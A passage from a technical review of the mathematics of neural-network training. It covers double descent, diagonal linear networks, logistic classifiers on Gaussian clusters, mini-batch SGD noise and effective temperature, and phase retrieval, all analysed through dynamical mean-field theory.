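With σ² = 0.5 and r² = 1, this gives 0.06 at α = 10, 0.5 at α = 2, 5 at α = 1.1, 4.6 at α = 0.9 and 1.0 at α = 0.5. At α = 1 there are just enough weights to fit every label, and fitting the noise in the weakest directions takes very large weights. With fewer examples, directions with s = 0 replace those with very small s. The training loss has no gradient along these directions, which Advani and Saxe call a frozen subspace. Training doesn't change the weights along them, so they fit neither signal nor noise and keep their initial error. This is why small starting weights matter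 when data are scarce.

The peak takes time to build. At α = 1.1 the slowest direction takes a time of about 460, compared with 12 at α = 2. The best ridge penalty removes the peak, giving excess errors of 0.71, 0.50 and 0.28 at α = 0.5, 1 and 2. In simulations of nonlinear networks, Advani and Saxe also found the worst overfitting where the model's complexity matched the number of examples, and both smaller and larger networks did better.

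### Broken ergodicity

Double descent is the rise and second fall of the test error as a model grows. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) interpret it as a phase transition in the training dynamics. They train the same linear model from starting weights of any size, using random mini-batches that include each example with probability γ, and solve the DMFT equations for very small steps. Without a weight penalty, the mini-batches only slow training, multiplying its speed by γ.

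Their argument rests on the response function. Above α = 1 it decays to zero, and the final test loss is a linear function of its integral over time, which diverges as α falls to one. Below α = 1 the response levels off at 1 − α, so a push on the weights has a permanent effect. They call this broken ergodicity, meaning that training explores only a slice of weight space fixed by the starting point. The fluctuation-dissipation relation, which ties responses to spontaneous fluctuations in equilibrium, also fails below α = 1. Li and Goldenfeld compare the permanent effect to the current that flows indefinitely in a superconductor.

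They also compute how the peak forms. Close to α = 1, the test loss divided by σ²/|1 − 1/α| is a single function of (1 − 1/α)²γt on both sides of the peak. At α = 1, the loss grows without limit as 0.66 σ²√(γt). A weak ridge penalty λ limits the peak's height to a value proportional to 1/√λ. Simulations with 10,000 examples agree with these predictions.

The results are narrower than the title suggests. Advani and Saxe's solution already included frozen directions and their dependence on the starting weights, and the new results are mainly the scaling near the peak and the link to equilibrium physics. The permanent memory does stop the model from fitting noise in the frozen directions, as Li and Goldenfeld argue, but it also stops the model from learning the signal there. In the example with σ² = 0.5 and r² = 1, the lowest final excess error below α = 1 is 0.91, compared with 1 for an untrained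 model and 0.5 after training on twice as many examples as dimensions. Because d is both the number of weights and the number of inputs that matter, making the model larger also makes the task larger. Li and Goldenfeld suggest random-feature models, which separate the two, as a test. They think the transition is probably universal across architectures, but know of no demonstration.

### Diagonal linear networks

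In all these cases the starting weights only add to the error. A small change to the model makes their size decide which solution training finds. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, applied DMFT to a model that is still linear in its inputs but writes each weight as

w_i = (u_i² − v_i²)/2

Gradient flow acts on u_i and v_i, which all start at the same value a, so w starts at zero. Without a weight penalty, the product u_i v_i stays at a², so each weight moves at a speed proportional to √(w_i² + a⁴).

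If a is large, this factor is close to a² for every weight, and the model trains like ordinary linear regression, only faster. If a is small, a weight that is still near zero barely moves, while one that has started to grow speeds up. With unlimited data, w_i grows as (a²/2) exp(|w*_i| t) and reaches the size of its target at about

t_i = (2/|w*_i|) ln(1/a)

For a = 0.01, the network learns a coordinate with target 2 at t = 4.6, one with target 1 at t = 9.2 and one with target 0.5 at t = 18.4. The loss stays flat at first, and then the network learns the coordinates one after another, starting with the largest target. With limited data the same pattern holds, but the growth rates no longer equal the targets.

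The starting scale also affects the final error if α is below one, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. From a large a, the flow ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares. As a shrinks, it ends closer to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have many zeros and is the better choice when the hidden vector has few nonzero entries. In simulations with α = 0.5 and a tenth of the entries nonzero, smaller starting weights gave a lower final error but slower convergence. The training loss approaches zero as exp(−2κt), and κ decreases as a decreases, so the slowdown continues after the flat stretch at the beginning. Above α = 1 the loss has only one minimum, so the trade-off disappears.

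With a weight penalty λ, training ends at the same sparse solution for every a. This solution balances the fit against the sum of absolute weights. A network with large starting weights first reaches the linear-regression solution and moves to the sparse one only at a time of about 2 ln(a)/λ. If α is below one, its test error can therefore fall long after it has fitted the training data, an effect known as grokking.

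Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove that the DMFT equations hold over any fixed span of training time for a slightly modified network in which very large weights are cut off. They derive the learning times, end points and convergence rates from those equations by non-rigorous analysis, although Woodworth and colleagues had proved in 2020 which solution the unpenalised flow selects. On gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the predicted final errors were accurate. The measured convergence rates differed from the predicted ones, but training still converged more slowly from smaller starting weights.

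## A linear classifier on Gaussian clusters

The logistic loss, unlike the squared loss, gives no closed-form training curve, so Mignacco and colleagues solved the effective equation numerically for a linear classifier and compared the result with simulations. The data are the two clusters introduced earlier, x = y v*/√d + √Δ z. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−v)), where the margin v = y w·x/√d is positive if the classifier gets the example right.

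Gaussian clusters are relevant to some real classification problems. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) cites evidence that the features in the last layer of a deep classifier collapse into well-separated clusters, which the final layer then classifies linearly. Its formulas for fully trained classifiers on Gaussian clusters also matched the test errors on some real binary tasks.

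### Test error as an angle

For a new example, the margin is

v = w·v*/d + √Δ y w·z/√d

The first term is the overlap m. The second is Gaussian with variance ΔC, where C is short for C(t,t), because the weights do not depend on the new example's noise z. The classifier errs when v is negative, which gives the test error quoted earlier:

½ erfc(m/√(2ΔC))

Doubling w doubles m and quadruples C, so the test error stays the same. The error depends only on the cosine m/√C between w and v*, so training can change it only by rotating the weights.

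The test loss depends on the length of the weights as well as their direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y given x is 1/(1 + exp(−2y v*·x/(Δ√d))), so the logistic loss on new data is lowest at w = 2v*/Δ. Longer weights in the same direction give the same classification errors but a higher loss, because the predicted probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

As an example, take Δ = 0.5 and α = 2. The simplest way to learn is to average the labelled examples:

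w = (1/α) Σ_μ y_μ x_μ/√d

The cluster centres add up to exactly v*, and the noise adds a random vector with variance Δ/α per component. So m = 1 and C = 1 + Δ/α = 1.25, which gives a test error of about 0.103, compared with 0.079 for w = v*.

No other method closes this gap. Mignacco calculated the Bayes-optimal error, which is the lowest average error any rule can reach if it has to infer v* from the data. The averaging rule reaches this error when the clusters are of equal size.

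### One step from zero

Gradient descent from w = 0 reaches the Bayes-optimal error in its first step. Each example pulls the weights towards y_μ x_μ with strength s = 1/(1 + e^v), where v is the example's margin. All margins start at zero, so every pull has strength ½, and a step of size η gives the average of the vectors y_μ x_μ times ηα/2. Mignacco and colleagues ran this case with α = 2, Δ = 0.5, η = 0.2 and no ridge penalty, and the test error rose from the second step onwards.

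Overfitting starts with the first step. After it, m = 0.2 and C = 0.05, so the margin of a new example has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.16. The step also moved the weights towards each training example, which adds (η/2)|x|²/d = 0.05 to that example's margin. The classifier therefore errs on 5.7% of the training examples and 10.3% of new ones.

In the second step the pulls are no longer equal, because examples with small or negative margins pull harder. These are mostly the ones whose noise points the wrong way. The spread in the pulls is still small, typically about 0.04 around 0.44, so the classifier moves away from the average only gradually.

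### Where training ends

Whether training accuracy can reach 100% depends on α. Mignacco gives the largest α at which a hyperplane can still separate the two classes in the training set:

α* = max over r of (1 − r²) / ∫₀^∞ u² φ(u + r/√Δ) du

Here r is the cosine between the weights and v*, and φ is the standard Gaussian density. For very noisy clusters α* falls to 2, which matches Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a linear classifier can fit random labels when there are fewer than two examples per dimension. For Δ = 0.5 the formula gives α* ≈ 6.7, so the training set at α = 2 is easy to separate even though the clusters overlap.

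Once every training example is on the right side, lengthening the weight vector always lowers the training loss, so without a penalty the loss has no minimum at finite length. The length grows roughly as the logarithm of time. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks as e^(−v), so the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution, the one whose smallest margin is largest for a given length.

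The calculation behind α* also locates this solution. Fix the length at |w|² = d. For each cosine r, the largest margin κ that all training examples can have follows from

α ⟨(κ − r − √Δ g)₊²⟩ = Δ(1 − r²)

where g is a standard Gaussian number and the subscript + sets negative values to zero. The maximum-margin solution has the r that makes κ largest. At α = 2 and Δ = 0.5 this is r = 0.68, compared with 0.89 for the average, and the test error is 0.167. About 36% of the training examples lie exactly at the smallest margin, and they alone determine the direction. The other 64% no longer help to average out the noise.

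So training accuracy and test error can rise together. Classifying the last few training examples correctly means rotating the weights towards the noise in those examples, which is possible because α is below α*.

The direction converges slowly at the end, at a rate of one over the logarithm of time. Mignacco found the same slow convergence when she lowered the ridge penalty instead of training longer. For α close to 2 and Δ = 1, the test error of the logistic loss was still changing at penalties around 10⁻⁹.

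### Starting weights and ridge penalty

In practice, training rarely starts from exactly zero. Mignacco and colleagues drew the initial weights with variance R = 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 5 and kept the other settings unchanged. Larger initial weights raised the early minimum of the test error. The random start adds a component to w that is unrelated to v*. After one step, the test error is about 0.12 for R = 0.01 and 0.39 for R = 1. By the time the learned component outgrows the random one, the training points already pull on w unequally. The weights eventually grow so large that the starting vector is negligible, so the final error does not depend on R.

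A ridge penalty λ limits the late rise, because it stops the weights from growing and so keeps the pulls similar. Mignacco's equations for the fully trained classifier make this precise. Dividing one of them by the square root of another gives

m/√(C − m²) = √(α/Δ) · ⟨s⟩/√⟨s²⟩

where the averages run over the training examples. The last factor is at most one and equals one only if all the pulls are the same. As λ goes to infinity, the weights shrink to zero, every pull returns to ½, and the classifier again points along the average. The best penalty for two equal clusters is therefore infinitely strong, for any loss with a downward slope and finite curvature at zero margin.

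Solving the equations for α = 2 and Δ = 0.5 gives these end points:

| Classifier | Cosine with v* | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| w = v* | 1 | 0.079 |
| Average, one step from zero, or λ → ∞ | 0.894 | 0.103 |
| Fully trained, λ = 1 | 0.888 | 0.105 |
| Fully trained, λ = 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.117 |
| Fully trained, λ → 0 (maximum margin) | 0.68 | 0.167 |

Mignacco and colleagues plotted whole training curves for λ = 0, 0.1 and 1, starting from R = 0.01. The late rise shrank as λ grew. Smaller mini-batches had a similar effect but slowed training.

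The optimality of an infinite penalty depends on exact symmetry. If a fraction ρ of the points belongs to one cluster, the classifier needs an offset as well as a direction. Mignacco shows that a very strong penalty then leads it to assign every point to the larger cluster. Its error is the smaller of ρ and 1 − ρ, even for ρ = 0.49999. Any finite sample is slightly unbalanced, so in her simulations the test error always deteriorated when λ became very large. In practice λ needs tuning, for example by cross-validation. With unequal clusters, even the best λ left the square and logistic losses above the Bayes-optimal error. The plain average still reached it, provided that its offset was set to

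(C/m)(Δ/2) ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

### Clusters with unequal variances

The one-step result also depends on the noise having the same variance in every direction. With a general noise covariance Σ and centres ±μ, the best direction is Σ⁻¹μ, but the first step from zero still points along the average, close to μ. Further training can then improve the direction before the classifier overfits.

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) studied this case with 10% of the labels flipped in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*. With 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions, the test error fell and then rose as gradient descent, started from zero weights, approached a perfect fit. They stop training when the weight vector is four times as long as Σ⁻¹μ. If the variances decay fast enough from one direction to the next, the excess error at that point shrinks with the number of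 examples n as fast as any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. For variances that decay as 1/i², the rate is n^(−2/3).

Classifiers that fit every training label do much worse. When d grows as n log n, Buna and colleagues prove that the excess error of any such linear classifier is at least of order 1/log n. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 0.05 takes about 90 examples with early stopping and about 500 million with a perfect fit. These results give rates for growing n rather than whole training curves, and n/d slowly goes to zero instead of staying fixed. The stopping rule requires the length of Σ⁻¹μ, which nobody knows in practice, so the result proves that a good stopping time exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

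In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar gap for data whose label probabilities follow a logistic function of a linear score. They also showed that the test loss approaches the best possible value as data accumulate if training stops early, but diverges at the end of training. The two-cluster formulas explain this divergence. The weights grow without limit, so the loss on each misclassified new example grows too, while the test error stays finite. Wu and colleagues also bounded the differences in length and angle between the early-stopped weights and a ridge solution, which supports treating the two as near substitutes.

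### Three clusters and the door activation

To get a non-convex problem, Mignacco and colleagues added a third cluster centred at the origin. It contains half the points and has label −1, while the two outer clusters at ±v*/√d have label +1. No single hyperplane separates these classes well, so the classifier uses a "door" activation, which predicts −1 if the output h = w·x/√d lies between −L and L and +1 otherwise. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(h² − L²))), with L fixed at 0.7.

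A new point from the central cluster has an output with mean zero and variance ΔC, and the classifier errs if |h| exceeds L. For the outer clusters the mean is ±m, and the classifier errs if |h| is below L. Mignacco and colleagues combine the two cases into the test error

½ erfc(L/√(2ΔC)) + ¼ [erf((L − m)/√(2ΔC)) + erf((L + m)/√(2ΔC))]

where erf = 1 − erfc. Because L is fixed, the length of the weights now matters as well as their direction. For Δ = 0.05, weights along v* do best at m ≈ 1.3, where the error is about 0.018. That is also the error of an ideal classifier that knows the centres.

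If m = 0, the formula gives a test error of exactly 0.5 for every C. The overlap stays at zero, as in phase retrieval, because the loss depends on h², so w and −w have equal loss. DMFT therefore predicts a test error of 0.5 at every finite time from a random start. Starting at w = 0, the best choice for two clusters, also fails here because the gradient is zero and w never changes.

In simulations the classifier nevertheless learns, because at finite d a random start has a small overlap, which grows exponentially. The average initial size of this overlap is √(2R/(πd)), which for R = 1 is 0.036 at d = 500 and 0.008 at d = 10,000. Mignacco and colleagues corrected the theory by starting the DMFT equations from the average overlap at the given d instead of from zero.

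Simulations tested this for d = 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, with α = 2, Δ = 0.05, R = 1 and no ridge penalty. Theory and simulation differed slightly at intermediate times, less so in larger systems, and agreed at long times. Linearising the dynamics for small outputs gives a growth rate of about 1.3 at these settings, so increasing d from 500 to 10,000 delays learning by only just over one unit of time. The runs lasted about 120 units, long enough to show clearly that the classifier soon learns in practice, although in the theory it never does.

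The repair adds a finite-size effect by hand to an infinite-size theory. It works because the initial overlap matters only through this early growth. However, it describes just a typical run, because the initial overlap varies between runs by an amount comparable to its average magnitude, and this relative spread does not shrink as d grows.

Once learning is under way, the three-cluster curves resemble those for two clusters. At α = 3 and Δ = 0.05, a stronger ridge penalty kept the weights shorter and limited overfitting. At Δ = 0.1 without a penalty, larger initial weights again gave a worse early minimum. The loss can have many spurious minima, depending on α and Δ. Mignacco and colleagues did not count them, so it is unclear whether gradient descent avoided bad minima in these runs or encountered none.

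Finite-size effects are milder when no symmetry has to break. Panahi (2026), in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, proved that the DMFT equations for full-batch training on Gaussian clusters become exact in the proportional limit. The proof covers a fixed number of steps and sufficiently smooth updates, and it assumes that the averages in the equations converge to definite values. Panahi also derived the first corrections for finite systems. The averages fluctuate by order 1/√n, which changes expected values only by order 1/n. For a single neuron with 2,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the predicted fluctuation size was close to that measured over 100,000 runs. The correction formula relies on an unproved step, and it was inaccurate for an activation function with a kink.

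### Fresh examples at every step

Late overfitting in the two-cluster model comes from reusing examples. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2026), in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed SGD that uses each example only once. Because each step uses a new example, ordinary differential equations can describe the dynamics without a memory kernel. These equations track the overlaps and lengths along the eigenvectors of the noise covariances. They allow several classes with different covariances, and the number of classes can grow as log d. Time in these equations is the number of examples used divided by d, so a longer run also uses more data.

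For two clusters with equal noise in all directions and the logistic loss, Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi prove that the overlap and the length of the weights stay bounded. The loss levels off above zero, at a value that depends on the learning rate. In full-batch training on a fixed set with α < α*, the weights instead grow without bound.

The weights again grow without limit if the distribution itself is separable. In one example, neither class has any noise in a quarter of the directions, and those directions contain a quarter of the squared distance between the centres. The loss then falls as 1/t and the length of the weights grows as log t. The weights turn towards the noiseless part of the centre direction, so their cosine with the full centre direction approaches √(1/4) = ½. This rotation away from the centres improves the classifier because it turns the weights towards directions with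 no noise to fit. The proof assumes that the pulls of different examples stay concentrated along the trajectory, an assumption that the simulations support.

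## Mini-batch noise in the linear classifier

Mini-batches make gradient descent noisy even when the dataset is fixed. In the simplest version, SGD puts each example in the mini-batch with probability b, independently at every step. Let s_μ(t) be 1 while example μ is in the batch and 0 otherwise. The update is then

w(t + η) = w(t) − η [λw(t) + Σ_μ s_μ(t) ℓ'(y_μ, h_μ) x_μ/√d]

A batch holds bn examples on average, and b = 1 is full-batch gradient descent.

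The noise in this rule disappears as the step size η goes to zero. A short stretch of training of length δ contains δ/η steps. The pulls of one example over that stretch add up to bδℓ' on average, with variance b(1 − b)ηδℓ'², which vanishes with η. The dynamics then become gradient flow with the forces of the data multiplied by b. This is why Li and Goldenfeld found that, without a weight penalty, mini-batches only slow down linear regression.

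A common way to keep the mini-batch noise is to add Gaussian white noise to gradient flow, with a variance proportional to the step size η. Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object that this sends η to zero in the gradient term while keeping it finite in the noise. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) points out that the limit is consistent if the step size and the batch size go to zero together at a fixed ratio. This condition cannot be met when the batch is a fixed fraction of the data, so Mignacco and colleagues changed the algorithm instead.

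### Persistent SGD

In persistent SGD, examples stay in or out of the batch for a while. An example outside the batch enters at rate 1/τ, and an example inside leaves at rate (1 − b)/(bτ). The average stay is therefore τ outside and bτ/(1 − b) inside, which keeps a fraction b of the examples in the batch at any time. These rates make sense in continuous time, so the noise survives when η goes to zero. Its memory is short but finite:

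⟨s(t)s(t')⟩ − b² = b(1 − b) exp(−|t − t'|/(bτ))

With a finite step, setting τ = η/b recovers ordinary SGD, because an example is then in the next batch with probability b whether or not it is in the current one.

In DMFT, a single random switch s(t) with these rates replaces the n switches of the real system. For the two clusters, the effective equation becomes

du/dt = −(λ + λ̂(t)) u(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M_R(t,t') u(t') dt' + ξ(t) − √Δ s(t) ℓ'(y, h(t))

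While s(t) = 0, the example exerts no force on its own output, which moves only because of the other examples. The same factor multiplies ℓ' and ℓ'' in the averages for λ̂, M_C, M_R and the overlap m. The noise covariance, for example, becomes

M_C(t,t') = αΔ⟨s(t) s(t') ℓ'(y, h(t)) ℓ'(y, h(t'))⟩

The noise ξ now has two sources. One is the fixed data, which also produces noise in full-batch training. The other is the turnover of the batch, which produces noise that decorrelates over a time of about bτ.

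The same equations describe ordinary SGD at a finite step size when they are discretised with time step η and a new s is drawn at every step.

### Smaller batches on two clusters

Mignacco and colleagues trained the classifier with the logistic loss and no penalty at α = 2, Δ = 0.5 and 1/τ = 0.6, for b = 1, 0.3 and 0.1. Theory and simulation agreed even for the smallest batches. As b decreased, the test error reached its early minimum later and was lower late in training. A ridge penalty in full-batch training also lowered the late error, but did not delay the minimum.

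Part of this effect is due to slower training. The update sums the gradients from the samples in the batch without dividing by b, so at b = 0.1 the data's contribution to the update is on average a tenth of its full-batch size. Stretching the full-batch curve tenfold in time would by itself delay the minimum and lower the error at any given late time. Mignacco and colleagues claim a benefit only for the time window they plotted.

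The comparison at fixed b = 0.3 separates the effect of noise from that of speed, because only the persistence changes. Shorter persistence gave a lower early minimum, and the curves approached that of ordinary SGD, so persistent noise is harmful at this stage. The reason is easiest to see when the weights start at zero, because the first step then averages only the examples in the batch, as if α were bα. At b = 0.3 that gives a test error of 0.148, compared with 0.103 for the whole dataset. Ordinary SGD brings in other examples at the next step, but with 1/τ = 0.15, the slowest switching in the comparison, an example stays in the batch for about 14 steps of size 0.2, and the weights learn too much from the first batch.

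For the three-cluster task, smaller batches and stronger penalties both kept the weight vector shorter. Those runs had a penalty λ = 0.1, and the term λw is not multiplied by b. At b = 0.2 the penalty was therefore five times stronger relative to the data than in full-batch training, so some of the resemblance to ridge regularisation came directly from the update rule.

### An effective temperature

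To measure the noise, Mignacco and Urbani replaced the logistic loss with the squared hinge loss, which is ½(κ − v)² for an example with margin v below κ and zero otherwise. An example therefore adds nothing to the gradient of this loss once its margin reaches κ. If no weight vector gives every example a margin of at least κ, or if there is a ridge penalty, the loss has a single minimum above zero. Full-batch gradient descent stops at this minimum, while SGD keeps moving around it because the gradient there is zero over the whole dataset but not over a batch.

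In thermal equilibrium, the fluctuation-dissipation relation fixes the response function. For t > t' it reads

R(t,t') = −(1/T) ∂C(t,t')/∂t

where T is the temperature. Integrating over time gives

∫ from t' to t of R(t'',t') dt'' = [C(t',t') − C(t,t')]/T

A plot of the integrated response against the correlation is therefore a straight line with slope −1/T. SGD is not in equilibrium, but DMFT gives both functions, and one can read an effective temperature from the slope once the motion is stationary.

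For ordinary SGD the line was essentially straight. At α = 6, Δ = 1, λ = 1, b = 0.1 and η = 0.1, its slope gave a temperature of 0.015. The temperature rose with the step size η and went to zero as η did. For persistent SGD, the line was straight only for time separations longer than the memory of the batch. Over shorter times the batch hardly changes and the weights move smoothly, so the effective temperature is lower and goes to zero as the separation does. The long-time effective temperature was about 0.05 at α = 8, b = 0.3 and τ = 2, whether the starting weights had variance 1, 0.1 or 0.01.

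Longer persistence raised the temperature. If examples stay in the batch long enough, the weights settle near the minimum of the loss on that batch alone. Newly arriving examples then fit badly and produce large gradients.

The dependence on batch size surprised Mignacco and Urbani. The temperature was highest at intermediate b and fell towards both ends. A simple estimate for ordinary SGD explains this. Membership in the batch has variance b(1 − b), so the random part of the force on a weight acts like white noise with temperature

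T ≈ ½ η b(1 − b) αΔ⟨ℓ'²⟩

In the run at α = 6, the mean squared pull at the minimum is about 0.55 if κ = 1, and the formula gives 0.015, consistent with the measured value. The factor b(1 − b) vanishes at b = 0 and b = 1. In persistent SGD the fluctuations have the same variance and last for about bτ, so at fixed τ they also vanish at both values of b.

The peak therefore depends on what stays fixed as b changes. Practitioners usually average the gradient over the batch instead of summing it. For ordinary SGD, averaging replaces b(1 − b) with (1 − b)/b, so the noise always increases as batches shrink.

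A second puzzle has a similar origin. In simulations at α = 6 and λ = 1, the final training loss, test error, overlap and weight length of SGD with b = 0.3 stayed different from those of full-batch descent even as η went to zero. The unscaled penalty accounts for the difference. As η goes to zero, SGD follows gradient flow with a penalty of λ/b ≈ 3.3 instead of 1, so it reaches a different minimum. Mignacco and Urbani instead inferred that the small-step limit of SGD is not gradient flow here.

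### Two runs from one start

If the classifier can give every example a margin of κ and there is no penalty, the effective temperature goes to zero by itself. Each random force is proportional to ℓ', so once ℓ' is zero for every example, the choice of batch no longer matters. Mignacco and Urbani call this self-annealing, after the slow cooling of a system so that it settles in a good state. They suggest that it matters more in phase retrieval, where bad minima surround the solution.

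A final temperature of zero says nothing about how noisy the path was. They therefore trained two copies on the same data from the same starting weights but with different batches, and measured the distance

D(t) = |w¹(t) − w²(t)|/√d

DMFT predicts this distance from two effective equations, one for each run. The equations share the label, the starting value and the projection of the example on the hidden direction, but each has its own switch, s¹ or s². Because both runs use the same data, their noises ξ¹ and ξ² are correlated, with covariance αΔ⟨s¹(t) s²(t') ℓ'¹(t) ℓ'²(t')⟩. Solving the two equations together gives the correlation C¹² between the runs, and the squared distance is D² = 2(C − C¹²), with C and C¹² taken at equal times.

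At α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5, the final distance grew with the persistence time τ and was largest at intermediate b. Simulations agreed with the theory. For data that the classifier could not fit, both the distance and the temperature varied with τ and b in the same way.

The noisier runs ended with fewer support vectors, the examples whose margin is exactly κ. Mignacco and Urbani estimated their number by stopping each run at a very small gradient and counting the examples still just below κ. Each support vector is a constraint that the final weights only just satisfy. With fewer of them, the weights can move in more directions without breaking a constraint, so Mignacco and Urbani expect such solutions to be more robust. All the solutions here form one connected region, so the result shows how noise affects where on the region's border training stops, not whether it leads training to one minimum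 over another. The comparison did not include test error.

### How far the Gaussian picture goes

The usual model of SGD is gradient descent plus Gaussian noise of strength η/B, where η is the step size and B is the batch size. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this ratio a temperature but note that it is not a thermodynamic one, because training generally does not reach thermal equilibrium. The ratio controls SGD only up to a critical batch size, which grows as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent that depends on the difficulty of the classification task. Below this size, practitioners can increase the batch size and step size in proportion to compute faster at the same noise level.

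A constant temperature does not describe mini-batch noise in the cluster model. Thermal noise would keep the weights moving once the classifier fits every example, whereas mini-batch noise stops. Mini-batch noise also depends on direction, and below α = 1 the frozen directions receive none. Urbani adds that the effective temperature of SGD is a true temperature only near the full-batch limit, where it is zero. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) cites several studies of deep networks in which the noise depended strongly on direction or had heavy tails, meaning that very large fluctuations were much more common than under a Gaussian.

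### Batches much smaller than the dataset

Persistent SGD needs batches that hold a fixed fraction of the data, which is unrealistic for large datasets. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, treat batches of B examples with B much smaller than n. They average the gradient over the batch and count time as η/d per step, so steps become infinitely short as d grows even though η stays fixed. They then replace SGD by a stochastic differential equation with the same mean and variance per step:

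dw = −λw dt − (1/α) Σ_μ ℓ'(y_μ, h_μ) (x_μ/√d) (dt + √(αT) dB_μ)

Here T = η/B, and each example has its own Brownian motion B_μ, a continuous random walk. The noise is Gaussian, but it still scales with each example's pull, so it also vanishes when the data fit. In DMFT, the formula for the output on a training example becomes

h(t) = ζ(t) − (1/α) ∫₀ᵗ R(t,t') ℓ'(y, h(t')) (dt' + √(αT) dB(t'))

where ζ is the same Gaussian part as before. The Brownian term has taken over the role of the switch s(t).

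These equations contain three earlier descriptions. With T = 0 they are the equations for gradient flow, which Celentano and colleagues proved in 2021. As α goes to infinity, the memory terms vanish and the equations describe online SGD, which never reuses an example, because a small batch drawn from a huge dataset almost never repeats one. For linear regression they reduce to the equations that Paquette and colleagues had derived from random matrix theory. Without a penalty, the training and test losses (as mean squared errors) are

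E_train(t) = E⁰_train(t) + T ∫₀ᵗ H₂(t − t') E_train(t') dt'

E_test(t) = E⁰_test(t) + T ∫₀ᵗ H₁(t − t') E_train(t') dt'

where E⁰ is the loss under gradient flow and H_i(t) = ∫ k^i exp(−2kt) ρ(k) dk, with ρ the Marchenko-Pastur density. At each moment the batches inject noise in proportion to the current training loss, and the noise then decays at a different rate along each eigenvector.

In the earlier regression example, with α = 2, label noise σ² = 0.5 and a start at zero, T = 0.5 raises the final training loss from 0.25 to 0.33 and the final excess test error from 0.50 to 0.58. If T is 2 or more, the training loss never settles. When α < 1 and T < 2, the training loss and the noise both go to zero. Runs that start at zero then reach the same weights as gradient flow, and so the same test error, because only one combination of the training inputs fits all the labels. Under the squared hinge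 loss, many combinations give every example enough margin, so the noise can affect the final weights.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi also tested a nonlinear case, logistic regression with 2,048 examples in 1,024 dimensions and batches of 10. The predicted training and test errors agreed well with those of SGD at several noise levels. Their proof covers the differential equation but not SGD itself. For nonlinear models with noise, the proof holds only up to a finite training time, which shrinks roughly as α²/T². They expect the equations to remain valid after that time.

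In concurrent work, *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, Fan and Wang (2026) derived the limit of SGD itself, for any batch size that grows more slowly than n. Their result shows how much the Gaussian replacement changes. Each example has a Poisson process instead of a Brownian motion, and the process jumps whenever SGD draws that example. During one pass's worth of steps, SGD draws an example once on average, but misses it with probability 37%. The Gaussian version has the same mean and variance, but it gives the example a negative weight with probability 16%, as if training had pushed the output away from its label.

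In linear regression, real SGD and its Gaussian approximation have the same overlap, weight length and losses at any step size, because these depend only on the mean and variance of the noise, but the distribution of the training outputs differs. For nonlinear models, the two versions agree when steps are small and differ when they are large. Fan and Wang trained single neurons for four passes with a large step and then switched to gradient flow. With a tanh activation, the two versions moved apart and then came back together, so they had probably been fluctuating around similar minima. With a sine activation, the gap remained, and real SGD ended with a larger overlap and shorter weights than the Gaussian approximation, as the Poisson equations predicted. Fan and Wang suspect that persistent SGD would reach different solutions again on such losses, but left that comparison to later work.

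## Phase retrieval from an informed start

In the linear classifier, mini-batch noise could change where training stopped, but there were no bad minima to escape. Phase retrieval has many, and in a 2021 study Mignacco and colleagues asked whether noise can determine if training succeeds. The loss per example is again ¼(h² − h₀²)², and the weights stay on the sphere |w|² = d. The labels contain no noise, so a run that brings the training loss to zero has found w* or −w*, and its test error is also zero.

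### Why the overlap has to start above zero

The starting weights are

w(0) = m₀ w* + √(1 − m₀²) z

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and m₀ is the chosen overlap. At t = 0 the weights do not yet depend on the data, so the outputs h and h₀ are jointly Gaussian with correlation m₀. The averages in the overlap equation are then easy to compute, and they give

dm/dt = 2α m(1 − m²)

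This equation would hold throughout training if fresh examples replaced the old ones at every moment. At α = 3, an overlap of 0.2 would then grow to 0.99 by t = 0.6. An overlap of zero stays at zero with either fresh or reused examples, so the DMFT equations show learning only from an informed start.

With a fixed training set, the overlap soon departs from this simple growth. Some runs at α = 3 are still stuck at t = 1,000, more than a thousand times the escape time that the fresh-data equation predicts.

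### How well it imitates a spectral start

The informed start stands in for spectral initialisation, which uses the leading eigenvector of the matrix Σ_μ T(y_μ) x_μ x_μᵀ, where T(y_μ) is the weight of example μ. An input with a large label has a large component along w* or −w*, so giving such examples more weight brings the leading eigenvector closer to the signal.

The m₀ that this method provides depends on α and the weighting T. In 2019, Luo, Alghamdi and Lu found the best weighting, which is T(y) = 1 − 1/y² for this problem. With this weighting, the standard formula gives an overlap of 0.80 at α = 2 and 0.92 at α = 3, so a start with m₀ = 0.8 at α = 2 is realistic. Mignacco and colleagues compared their algorithms at α = 3 from m₀ = 0.2, which is much less than a good spectral method would provide. A poor start makes a harder test, and they were not trying to build a competitive algorithm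 for phase retrieval.

A real spectral start also depends on the training data. Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, derived and proved the DMFT equations for this case. Before the first gradient step, the output on a training example is already

h(0) = ζ(0) · λ*/(λ* − T(y))

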